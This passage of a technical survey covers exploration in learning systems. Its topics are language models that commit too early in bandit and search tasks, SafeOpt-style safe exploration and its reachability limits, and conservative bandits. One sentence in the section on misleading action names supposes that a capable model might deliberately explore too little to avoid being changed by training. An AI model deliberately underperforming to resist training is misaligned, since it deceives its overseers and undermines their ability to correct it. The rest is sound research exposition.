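The three trained models perform similarly when they answer each problem once. But GTPO's model can no longer solve about one in twenty of the problems that the untrained model could sometimes solve, while the model trained with EP-GRPO, a method by some of the same researchers, shows no net loss. Each figure comes from a single run. Another model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and humans checked a sample.

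The most direct test is to resume training from a saved model several times, with and without more exploration, keeping everything else the same. If the continuations with more exploration reliably reach higher accuracy, the original run stopped too early. If all the continuations end at the same accuracy, the original run had converged. Tai and colleagues ran a similar test but also changed the learning rate.

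Researchers also disagree about remedies. Hao and colleagues found that giving uncertain tokens larger rewards can speed up a collapse once entropy has begun to fall. Jiang and colleagues keep the bonus but restrict it to plausible tokens at the most uncertain positions. Their method averaged 46.1% accuracy on five maths tests, against 44.5% with an ordinary bonus and 44.2% with none. Tai and colleagues argue against a strong bonus early in training, when the model already explores a great deal.

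Researchers disagree even about the theory. Hao and colleagues report that the entropy changes predicted by an earlier formula, the one behind Clip-Cov, had almost no correlation with the changes they observed. Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 for a closely related formula. Much of the difference probably comes from the inputs, because Yu and colleagues used measured changes in the model's outputs between two saved versions instead of predicting those changes from the rewards.

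### How well do models explore when they choose actions?

Training a model to complete tasks can make it explore less when it has no task. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had 100 steps to explore three environments without a task. After ordinary GRPO training on tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B reached 18.8% of checkpoints, down from 28.5%.

Researchers also give models bandit problems, describing the actions and past results in the prompt and asking for the next choice. Long runs take a lot of computation because the model must generate text for every choice, so researchers can't easily observe whether regret keeps growing. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) therefore introduced measures that work in short runs. The most useful is suffix failure, which *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) defines as never choosing the best action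 again from a given round onward.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Greedy Wins* that a model can get more reward and still explore less reliably. They trained Qwen2.5 models on problems with five actions and tested each model in 64 runs of 300 rounds. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model chose the best action in 63% of rounds and had an average reward of 0.79. After training to copy the choices of an upper-confidence-bound method, it chose the best action in 86% of rounds and had an average reward of 1.05. But in 6 of the 64 runs, the trained model never took the best action after round 150. This never happened with the untrained model. It happened in 3 runs with the method the model had copied, a difference that could easily be chance, and in 16 runs with a greedy learner.

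The trained model's written reasoning shows how it could permanently abandon a good action. As in UCB1, the original method's bonus for an action grows with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. The model instead used the logarithm of one plus the number of times it had tried that action. With the constant that Chen and colleagues used, the original bonus for an action tried once reaches 1.19 by round 300, while the model's version stays at 0.42 until the action is tried again. Training allowed this change because the original method nearly always takes the best-looking action late in a run, so a model that always does so matches it almost every time.

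The untrained model, by contrast, explored more than was worthwhile over 300 rounds, taking the best-looking action in only 65% of them.

Other studies find models that settle too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model had to pass work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds, without knowing which was better. Over 30 runs, most models chose one agent within the first few rounds and stuck with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models learn slowly and repeat their choices almost without variation, and that making their output more random changed their underlying behavior little. However, one of its two bandit problems is weak evidence of poor exploration, because both actions give a reward with probability 0.25 and repeating either one loses no expected reward.

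*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models 48 tries at each of three search tasks. In the first, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has one tall, narrow peak and seven lower ones. In the second, it explores a tree of hidden rewards where some branches start well but soon level off. In the third, it sets 15 variables to true or false and learns only how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. The score is the best result found, as a share of the best possible. Here are the averages over at least 40 runs, first for one run of 48 tries and then for the best of four separate runs of 12.

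| | Hidden curve | Tree | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.72 |
| Simple program, one run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The simple programs are a few lines long. The one for the third task tries 24 random settings, then changes one variable at a time from the best one. Of the 120 conditions, 80 are copies of a single condition that depends on four variables. A random setting meets it with probability 1/16, so 24 random settings have about a 79% chance of including one that does. In the failed run that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-7B changed only a few variables at a time from its first guess, so it could easily miss the condition and score no more than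 a third.

An ideal explorer should gain nothing from splitting its tries into separate runs, since a single run could make the same tries and use each result to choose the next. The gains in the table therefore suggest that the models used long runs badly, because they stayed near whatever they found first. Replacing the record of past tries with a periodic summary also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the hidden curve from 0.33 to 0.62.

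The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because JafariRaviz and colleagues designed the tasks to penalize early commitment and chose simple programs suited to those tasks. They also ran GPT-5 itself at minimal reasoning effort. But more reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models. GPT-5 mini scored 0.58 on the hidden curve at medium effort, against 0.77 at minimal.

### When the names of the actions mislead

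A bandit method such as UCB1 uses only numbers, but a language model also processes the names of the actions. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose between three actions with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one version the names were random strings. In another they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either matching the rewards or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The figures below show regret in a clothing recommendation task, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best action) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

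| Model | Accurate names | Random strings | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

UCB1 scored 0.15. With random names, Qwen and Gemini explored about as well as UCB1. With swapped names, OLMo took the worst action in every round, although trying each action once would have revealed the best one. Gemini nearly always tried all three actions, but it also went wrong when the names described clothes that would plausibly suit the customer, and its regret was 0.56 when those names were misleading.

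Relying on an option's name can be reasonable. The name provides a starting belief, like those in the previous section, and accurate names let Qwen skip almost all exploration. A model that chooses "Highest" because of its name and receives 25 also cannot know that 75 was available. But the models relied on the names so heavily that they never checked them. A negative first reward made Qwen and OLMo much more likely to try something else, probably because a loss looks bad on any scale. Warning the models that names might mislead, and telling them to explore, usually lowered regret when the names were wrong and raised it when they were right. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

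These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models that Austin and colleagues tested are small or mid-sized, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best with the names swapped, still had trouble in the task where names carried the most information. A sufficiently capable model might also explore too little on purpose, for instance to avoid being changed by training, and its results alone might not show whether the failure was deliberate.

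## How can a safety rule keep a learner from ever finding the best policy?

A safety rule can lower a learner's reward in three ways. For example, a doctor may be looking for the best dose of a painkiller. The rule may forbid the best policy. If 12 mg relieves the most pain but the rule forbids doses above 10 mg, the doctor will never prescribe 12 mg, however much they learn. The rule may instead allow the best policy but block the trials needed to find it. If 8 mg is harmless and works best, but the doctor may prescribe only doses that past results show to be safe, those results may never justify trying 8 mg. Or the rule may only delay the discovery, for instance by letting the doctor raise the dose by no more than 1 mg a month.

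The three cases differ in their regret measured against the best policy that the rule allows. A doctor who may not exceed 10 mg can still find the best dose up to 10 mg, so this regret can be sublinear. Requiring a learner to perform almost as well as a baseline policy (a known, acceptable policy it can fall back on) usually causes a delay, which adds regret for a while. Blocked trials make regret linear, because the doctor settles permanently on a worse dose even though the best one is within the limit. The doctor cannot detect this loss from the records, which contain no results for the best dose.

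### Expanding a safe set with SafeOpt

A learner that must never try an unsafe action needs a way to judge actions it has not yet tried. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which does this by working outwards from actions already shown to be safe. One test used data from rats with spinal cord injuries. The actions were placements of electrodes that stimulate the spine, and a bad placement can be painful.

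In their version, an action is safe if its average reward is above a fixed threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated safety from reward, because a robot controller can follow its path closely on average and still occasionally exceed a physical limit. Each action a then has an unknown reward f(a) and an unknown safety value g(a), and is safe if g(a) is at least 0. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of both.

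The learner must have a starting safe set, S₀, of at least one action that it knows to be safe. That action can have a poor reward, so for a mobile robot, a controller that barely moves it would do. The learner must also know a number L that limits how fast safety can change, so that two actions a distance of 1 apart differ in safety by at most L.

The learner models reward and safety with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions. For each action, a Gaussian process gives a predicted value and a standard deviation, which is small near past trials and large far from them. The learner uses these to calculate lower and upper confidence bounds on each action's reward and safety, wide enough that all the bounds hold at once with high probability.

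After each trial, the learner expands its safe set. Write l_n(a) for the lower bound on the safety of action a after n rounds. The new safe set is

$$S_n = \{a' : l_n(a) - L\,|a-a'| \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } a \in S_{n-1}\}$$

So the learner assumes that the safety of a is as low as the data allow, and that safety falls as fast as possible from a to a′. If the safety of a′ would still be at least 0, the learner certifies a′ as safe.

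The learner then picks two groups of actions from the safe set. The possible maximisers are those whose upper bound on reward is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, so they could still be the best. The possible expanders are those that would let the learner certify at least one new action as safe if their own safety were as high as its upper bound. The learner tries whichever action in these two groups it is most uncertain about, updates its model and repeats the process.

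The expanders are necessary because trying an action with a low reward can still provide useful information about safety. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always takes the certified action with the highest upper bound on reward, in 100-trial runs from 100 starting points on each of 100 random functions. The simpler method did worse on average because it sometimes ignored poorly rewarded actions at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum. Optimism about rewards is enough in an ordinary bandit problem, but it doesn't lead a learner to test the edge of the safe set.

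They also ran an upper-confidence-bound method with no safety rule, and on average it found higher rewards than any cautious learner could have reached. "Safe" here means only that the reward is above a threshold, so the best action is always safe in these problems. The cautious learner fell short only because the safety rule kept it from trying some actions.

### The safely reachable optimum

SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the actions that the learner can reach by safe steps. Suppose the learner can measure safety to within an error ε. Start from S₀ and add every action that the learner could certify if it had measured everything in S₀ this precisely. Then do the same from the larger set, and repeat until nothing new qualifies. Call the result R̄_ε(S₀). With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after a finite number of trials the recommended action â satisfies

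$$f(\hat a) \ge \max_{a \in \bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)} f(a) - \varepsilon$$

The maximum on the right is the reward of the safely reachable optimum, the best policy the learner can find by trying only policies already shown to be safe. The required number of trials grows with the size of the reachable set, and it grows at least as fast as 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

An example with seven actions shows how far the learner can end up from the best safe action. The actions are points 0 to 6 on a line, and an action is safe if its safety value is at least 0. The learner knows that this value changes by at most 1 between neighboring points. It starts at point 0 and, for simplicity, measures everything exactly.

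| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The safety of point 0 is 1, so the safety of point 1 is at least 1 − 1 = 0, and the learner may try it. Point 1 also turns out to have a safety of 1, so the learner may try point 2. Point 2 has a safety of 0.5, so point 3 could have a safety as low as −0.5. Points 0 and 1 are further away and give even weaker guarantees, so the learner stops expanding. Every point on the line is safe and the best one is point 6, but the learner settles on point 2 and loses 0.4 in every round, or 400 over 1,000 rounds.

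More trials do not help, because the learner already knows the safety of points 0 to 2 exactly. A tighter limit on how fast safety changes helps only a little. The smallest correct limit is 0.5, the largest change between neighbours. With it, the learner can certify point 3, because point 1 has a safety of 1 and two steps can lower that by at most 1. But point 3 has a safety of 0.4, so the safety of point 4 could be as low as −0.1, and the learner cannot go further. It could do so only if it assumed a limit of 0.4 or less, which its own measurements at points 1 and 2 contradict.

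Noise makes the problem worse. To leave point 0, the learner in this example would need to be sure that the safety at that point is a full 1, and it could not be sure with even a small measurement error.

Large gaps between actions can also trap the learner. If it could also try positions a quarter of a step apart, with safety values between those of the neighbouring points, every position would have a safety of at least 0.4. That is more than enough to certify the next position, so the learner would reach point 6. For the same reason, a learner choosing drug doses can get stuck if the drug comes only in large tablets, where a liquid would let it continue. When actions vary continuously, the learner gets stuck only if safety somewhere on the way falls below 0, or so close to 0 that the learner cannot measure the difference. This can happen in robotics, where two separate ranges of controller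 settings may both work although the settings between them are unsafe.

The limit L is hard to choose in practice, and some methods do without it. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) certify an action as safe when the Gaussian process's lower bound on its safety is at least 0. Their method tries the actions expected to reveal most about the safety of others. Its guarantee still covers only the optimum reachable from the starting point.

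The Gaussian process can't replace the missing evidence, because its predictions for actions far from any trial return to the learner's starting belief. If that belief is centred on a safety of 0, as is common, such an action is as likely to be unsafe as safe. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) analyse theoretically why such methods, using data from one task, cannot discover safe regions separated from the starting region by an unsafe gap.

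### When no cautious learner can do better

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove that no method helps in cases like this example if the learner must be safe in every round.

Unlike the usual bandit learner, theirs sees after every round what each action would have earned, so it doesn't need to explore to learn about rewards, only about safety. It has a set of candidate safety functions, one of which is true, and gets a noisy measurement of the safety of each action it takes. Regret compares its reward with that of the best action that is safe in every round.

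Let 𝒢_t be the candidates that still fit the data in round t. The learner keeps two sets of actions:

$$O_t = \{a : g(a) \ge 0 \text{ for at least one } g \in \mathcal{G}_t\}, \qquad P_t = \{a : g(a) \ge 0 \text{ for every } g \in \mathcal{G}_t\}$$

The optimistic set O_t contains every action that might be safe, and with high probability it includes every safe action. The pessimistic set P_t contains only actions that must be safe. The method chooses a good action from O_t, as if the rule did not exist, then replaces it with one from P_t. In the seven-point example, the optimistic set always contains all seven points, while the pessimistic set stops growing once it contains points 0, 1 and 2.

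The impossibility result concerns a set P* with three properties. Every action in it is safe. For every action outside it, some candidate agrees with the true safety function on all of P* but makes the outside action unsafe, so exact knowledge of P* is not enough to expand it. And the best action in P* earns at least c* less than the best safe action. If such a set contains all the actions that the learner knows to be safe at the start, then

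$$\text{Regret}_T \ge T c^*$$

For any action outside P*, some candidate fits everything the learner has seen and makes that action unsafe. If that candidate were true, a learner that tried the action would have seen the same results, made the same choice and broken the rule. A learner that guarantees safety under every candidate must therefore stay inside P*, except with the small failure probability the guarantee allows, and so it loses at least c* in every round.

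Points 0 to 2 are such a set, with c* = 0.4. A candidate with safety values 1, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5 never changes by more than 1 per step and agrees with everything the learner can measure, yet it makes every point beyond 2 unsafe. This candidate traps the learner much as a decoy traps a greedy learner, except that the greedy learner could escape by exploring on purpose. Here the safety rule forbids the trial that would show whether the candidate is correct.

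Sridharan and Yoo also ask when the pessimistic set will keep growing. In each round, they compare the reward the learner gives up by staying inside P_t with its remaining uncertainty about the safety of the action it takes. Giving up reward can be worthwhile if the trial is informative. Under some technical conditions, if the average reward given up stays above what a fixed multiple of this uncertainty can justify, a set like P* exists and regret is linear. So a learner gets stuck when it keeps giving up reward to stay safe but has nothing left to learn from the actions it is allowed to take.

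### A small margin of safety

The simplest case of total failure is a learner whose only known safe action is to do nothing. Suppose an action a is a list of numbers, such as how far to turn each of several dials, and its safety is −w·a, where w·a is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights w. If the learner leaves every dial at 0, safety is 0 whatever the weights are. Its safety measurements then contain only noise, so it never learns which way it could safely turn any dial, however many rounds it plays.

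A small margin changes this. Suppose an action is safe if w·a is at most b, for some known b above 0, and the learner knows that every action of length up to b is safe. Now it can turn every dial slightly in either direction and measure the effect. Because safety is a weighted sum, the effect of a small turn also predicts the effect of a large one. In this case, for rewards that are also weighted sums, Sridharan and Yoo give a method whose regret is at most of the order of

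$$\frac{d}{b}\,\sqrt{T}\,\log\frac{T}{d\delta}$$

where d is the number of dials and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Regret is sublinear again, though halving b doubles the bound. The method picks the action it would like to take and shrinks it towards 0 until it is certainly safe. The shrunken action points in the same direction, so taking it provides information about exactly the action the learner wants.

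Suppose there is one dial, the reward equals its setting, b = 0.2, and the true weight is 0.25, but the learner knows only that the weight is between −1 and 1. The highest safe setting is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. At first the weight could be 1, so the learner may go only to 0.2. Once its measurements show that the weight is at most 0.5, it may go to 0.4, and once they show at most 0.3, it may go to 0.67. Larger settings also make the effect easier to distinguish from noise, so the learner's estimate improves faster as the setting rises. The setting approaches 0.8 and the loss per round shrinks to zero, so in this case the safety rule only delays the learner.

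The two examples differ in how much the learner can infer about untried actions from a safe trial. On the dial, one unknown number determines the safety of every setting. On the line of seven points, knowing the safety value of point 2 only narrows the value of point 3 to between −0.5 and 1.5. For problems with a finite number of actions, Sridharan and Yoo recover sublinear regret by assuming that, for any two candidates, some action in the starting safe set has clearly different safety values under the two. The candidates that keep the learner at point 2 agree on every point it may try, so they violate this assumption.

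Most of the difficulty also disappears if the rule limits only the average violation over time. Sridharan and Yoo show that the learner can then take actions from the optimistic set. Its regret is no larger than that of a learner that knows from the start which actions are forbidden, and for weighted sums the average violation falls to zero. In the seven-point example, this learner would try point 6 in the first round, because it might be safe, and would find that it is the best action.

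If the pessimistic candidate were true instead, the learner would measure a safety of −3.5 in that trial. Since safety changes by at most 1 per step, the learner could also rule out points 3, 4 and 5, and would break the limit only once. Whether one violation is acceptable depends on the harm it causes, and an average is a poor measure if a single mistake can't be undone.

### Watching the system and stepping in

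SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event, in which the learner picks an action and then finds out whether it was safe. But a robot moves through many states during a trial, and an observer can often see a failure coming. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to let a learner try controllers that it can't certify as safe beforehand. If the robot approaches a state from which the learner is no longer sure of recovering, the learner switches to a backup controller that it knows is safe from there.

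GoSafe works in three stages. The learner first runs SafeOpt, which finds the best controller settings it can reach from the starting ones. It then runs known safe controllers from many different starting states to learn which states they can recover from. Finally, it tries settings anywhere in the range, including ones far outside the safe set, and intervenes when necessary. If a trial ends without an intervention, the settings are safe, and the learner runs SafeOpt again around them. If it has to intervene, it marks the settings as failed, but may try them again once it has learned to recover from more states.

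In the seven-point example, the learner could try point 5 or 6 under supervision. Either trial would reveal a safety of 1 and make the best action safely reachable. The impossibility result still holds, because "take action 6, but switch back if the system gets close to the limit" is a new action that the learner can show to be safe in advance. Adding such actions enlarges the safely reachable set.

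The method needs more than SafeOpt does:

- The learner must be able to observe the state during a trial, and the state must contain everything that matters for what happens next.
- Danger must build up slowly enough for an intervention to work. A doctor can stop an infusion at the first bad sign, but cannot take back an injection.
- The learner must know a limit on how fast safety changes with the state as well as with the settings.
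- Safety must depend on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to a wall. A limit on a total, such as the radiation a patient receives over a whole treatment, does not fit, because switching to a backup can't undo the amount already received.

GoSafe is certain to find the best safe policy only if, throughout the trial, that policy keeps the system in states from which the learner knows how to recover. If the best controller meets the safety constraints but swings the robot through a position outside those states, the learner will interrupt it every time and never observe that it would have worked.

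Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to an arm that a motor rotates to keep the pole upright. The learner tuned two controller settings. It spent 20 trials on SafeOpt in the starting region and 100 on learning where it could recover, then searched more widely. It had to stop most of the wider trials early, but eventually found a second safe region. The best settings there earned slightly more than the best in the first region, and the pole never fell. A method that avoids risky settings without ruling them out found about equally good settings after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but the pendulum failed 10 times in the first run and 7 in the second.

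The test shows that separate safe regions exist on real hardware and that a learner can get from one to another without a failure. The gain required more than 100 extra trials and was small, so plain SafeOpt's result would have been nearly as good on this machine.

### Later work on separate safe regions

GoSafe maps the possible states on a grid, which becomes impractical when more than about three numbers describe the state. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by recording the states the system passes through whenever a safe controller runs. The rest of that run was safe, and what happens next depends only on the present state, so the same controller is a valid backup from each recorded state. During a risky trial, the learner checks whether the current state is close enough to a recorded one, allowing for how far the system could move before the next measurement.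 If not, it switches to the backup with the largest safety margin.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm whose state is described by six numbers. In a simulated reaching task, SafeOpt barely improved on its starting settings in 200 trials, because those were already close to the best in their region. GoSafeOpt found the separate region and came within 0.007 of the best result from an exhaustive search of the simulation. Over 20 runs, an average of 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures happened in the stage that works like SafeOpt, and the researchers expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region.

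On the real arm, the task was to follow a path close to a wall without touching it. In three runs of 50 trials, neither GoSafeOpt nor SafeOpt hit the wall, and GoSafeOpt found clearly better settings, which were more aggressive than the manufacturer's. But Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task has separate safe regions. SafeOpt may have been slower rather than permanently stuck, and might have reached the same settings with more trials.

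Data from a related task can also help a learner reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. Li and colleagues combine the learner's trials with plentiful data from a related task, such as a simulation or an earlier machine of the same type. Where the two tasks behave similarly, this data can show that a distant region is safe before the learner has tried anything in it. Unsafe trials do no harm in a simulation, so simulated data can cover the unsafe region too. The safety guarantee then depends on how accurately the learner models the relationship between the two tasks.

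Much recent work keeps SafeOpt's structure and therefore has the same limit. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) handles measurements with occasional extreme errors but guarantees only the best action in the reachable set. The methods in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) and *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) still need at least one safe action to start with and keep every trial inside the safe set. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on tuning mobile networks, notes that a learner with a poor starting set and cautious settings may never get beyond the region around its start.

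Whether a learner finds the best action can therefore depend on its starting set. Li and colleagues point out that without outside data, experts have to supply safe examples from each separate region. In the seven-point example, one extra safe point is enough. A learner that knows at the start that points 0 and 6 are safe finds the best action as soon as it tries point 6. It works inwards from both ends and certifies every point except point 3, which it doesn't need.

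## What does cautious exploration cost when the best policy can still be reached?

If the best policy can still be reached, a cautious learner usually gives up a limited amount of reward, and its loss per round still falls to zero. It occasionally returns to a known policy to make up for its experiments, and does so less often as its estimates improve. The reward it gives up depends mainly on how much loss the rule restricting exploration allows. If the rule allows none, the loss can become permanent.

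### Paying for experiments out of a budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point along the way. In their model, the learner has one baseline action with a known average reward μ₀, which is the current page, and K other actions with unknown averages. After every round t, the actions taken so far must satisfy

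$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the learner's budget.

Suppose the baseline's mean reward μ₀ is 0.5 and the allowed fractional loss α is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.45. Each baseline play gives 0.05 more than this minimum on average, while trying an action that might give no reward could fall 0.45 short. The learner therefore needs nine baseline plays to cover each such trial. In general it needs (1 − α)/α plays per trial, regardless of μ₀, which is 99 for α = 0.01 and one for α = 0.5.

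Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

1. It computes a range for every action's average reward, which narrows as the trials of that action accumulate.
2. It picks the action with the highest upper end, much as UCB1 does.
3. It works out what the budget would be after taking that action if every action tried so far, including this one, paid only the lower end of its range.
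4. If that budget is not negative, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the baseline action.

With the numbers above, the learner plays the baseline for nine rounds and tries something new in the tenth. The constraint holds in every round if all the ranges contain the true averages, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

In step 3, the learner also revalues its past trials. Suppose it has tried a new page 20 times and still can't rule out that the page earns nothing. Those trials have used up 9 of the budget, which is what 180 baseline plays add. If later results show that the page earns at least 0.45, the trials no longer count as a loss and the learner gets all 9 back. If the page's true average is 0.6, each further trial eventually adds almost 0.15, three times as much as a baseline play.

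### An added cost instead of a multiplied one

A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays only the baseline until its budget covers R, the largest regret that an upper-confidence method could have over all n rounds. This takes R/(αμ₀) rounds, or 20R in the example, after which the method explores freely. If the best action's mean reward is 0.1 higher than the baseline's, the waiting alone adds 2R of regret, so total regret can be three times what it would have been without the rule. R grows as about √n, and so does the waiting time.

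Conservative UCB avoids most of this because its experiments can use up only a limited amount of budget. Write Δ_a for the gap between action a and the best action, and Δ₀ for the baseline's gap. The learner drops a worse action after about 4L/Δ_a² trials, where L grows with the logarithm of n. Wu and colleagues bound the budget that each action can use up, divide the total by αμ₀ to get the number of baseline plays needed, and multiply by the Δ₀ that each play loses. Apart from a small constant, caution adds at most

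$$\frac{6L}{\alpha\mu_0}\sum_{a}\frac{\Delta_0}{\max\{\Delta_a,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_a\}}$$

to the regret. In their simulations, the baseline pays 0.5, one alternative pays 0.6 and three pay 0.4. With α = 0.1, the sum is 2.5 and the added cost is at most about 300L. The bound for telling the alternatives apart is only about 60L. Two fifths of the added cost comes from the best action itself, since the learner has to fund its trials until it can show that the action is good. These are upper limits, and in the simulations with α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

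Some penalty is unavoidable. For any learner that meets the constraint, if n is large enough, Wu and colleagues prove that some problem forces an expected regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \sqrt{\frac{Kn}{51.5}}\right\}$$

The first term is the loss due to the constraint, and the second is the loss due to learning. With four alternatives, a baseline of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the first is larger only if α is below about 0.6%.

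This lower bound assumes only that the constraint holds after the last round, so dropping the checks in earlier rounds does not improve the worst case, though it can help a great deal in practice. In the simulations, a method that had to meet the constraint only at the end had low regret because it explored in the early rounds, but it broke the constraint in those rounds.

If α is 0, playing the baseline adds nothing to the budget, so the learner can never try an action that might give less reward than the baseline. The penalty may also be higher if rewards do not have fixed averages. When an adversary chooses the alternatives' rewards, the method of Wu and colleagues has a penalty proportional to 1/(αμ₀)², a factor of 400 in the example instead of 20. They leave open whether a penalty this large is necessary.

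### Why the need for the baseline fades

The same approach works when the best action depends on the context. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. The learner keeps a set of weights that fit the results so far. It finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, but takes it only if the total reward would meet the constraint under the least favourable ones. Otherwise it follows the baseline policy. Its regret is at most that of the ordinary method, which grows roughly as √T, plus a term that does not grow with T.

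The extra term stops growing because the tolerated loss eventually exceeds the reward lost in experiments plus the uncertainty about it. The tolerated loss is a fixed share α of the baseline's total reward, so it grows in proportion to T, while the other two grow only as about √T. If the tolerated loss is 0.05T and the other two add up to 5√T, the tolerated loss catches up at T = 10,000, and after that the learner no longer needs the baseline. Halving α moves this point to 40,000 rounds.

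### When actions change the state

In a Markov decision process, returning to the baseline policy does not restore the learner's earlier state. Suppose a shop normally orders stock by a fixed rule, then tries a bolder rule and runs out. Going back to the usual rule will not immediately bring back the usual profit, because the shelves are now empty, as they would not have been under that rule.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to states where the learner can no longer meet the constraint. Following the baseline policy for a round may also add nothing to the budget, because the learner is in a worse state than the baseline policy would have reached.

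The constraint is hard even to state. If the learner's actual reward had to stay close to the baseline's in every round, even the best policy would sometimes violate it through bad luck. Garcelon and colleagues instead compare the expected reward of the sequence of policies the learner has run with that of the baseline policy from the same starting point.

CUCRL2 adds a check to UCRL2, which follows the best policy for the most favourable environment that fits the data. Before switching policies, the learner estimates the least that its past policies could have earned and the least that the new policy could earn. It must also account for how long the new policy will run, so each run may last at most one step longer than the previous one. If the total might fall short, the learner runs the baseline policy instead.

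Regret still grows as about √T, as it does for UCRL2. However, the number of baseline steps can also grow as √T, while in bandits it stays nearly constant. The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out traps. If the problem restarts from the same state after a fixed number of steps, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The baseline policy earned an average reward of 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603, so always following the baseline would lose about 2,700 in reward over 70,000 steps. CUCRL2's regret grew at the baseline's rate at first, then levelled off as the learner gained room to explore. CUCRL2 met the constraint throughout for every α they tried. UCRL2 learned faster but often broke the constraint during the first 15,000 steps,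 especially when α was small.

### Learning from preferences

In a dueling bandit, the learner never sees a reward. It shows a user two options, as a search engine or chatbot might, and learns only which one the user prefers. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) score each option by the probability that a user prefers it to the best option available. In every round, the scores of the better option in each pair shown so far must add up to at least 1 − α times the baseline's total.

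Deb and colleagues show that using the safety test of Kazerouni and colleagues unchanged can lead to linear regret, even if the learner knows exactly how good the baseline is. That test requires a lower bound on the total value of everything the learner has shown. Comparisons measure only differences in value, so the bound can stay loose however many comparisons the learner makes. Deb and colleagues therefore use a test that depends only on these differences.

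Falling back on the baseline is also a problem, because the learner gains no information from comparing the baseline with itself. Deb and colleagues pair the baseline with whichever promising option would be most informative. This is safe whichever option they choose, because the rule counts only the better of the two.

The experiments covered two settings, with 50 simulations of 10,000 rounds in each. In one, an option's value was a weighted sum of ten features and α was 0.05. In the other, the value was given by one of 64 more complicated functions and α was 0.02. The table gives regret relative to a learner without the constraint, followed by the lowest average ratio of the learner's total score to the baseline's.

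| | Weighted sum (ratio must be at least 0.95) | Complicated functions (at least 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 / 0.839 | 1 / 0.862 |
| Cautious learner | 1.39 / 0.991 | 2.69 / 1.014 |
| Always the baseline | 4.9 / 1 | 6.6 / 1 |

The unconstrained learner fell short of the required ratio for only about the first 100 rounds in one setting and 190 in the other. The cautious learners stayed well above it. In the first setting, the cautious learner used less than a fifth of its allowed loss, so it was probably more cautious than necessary. Deb and colleagues used tuning values outside their theory for both learners, so their theorems do not guarantee the safety observed in these runs.

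### Safe on average, in most episodes or in every episode

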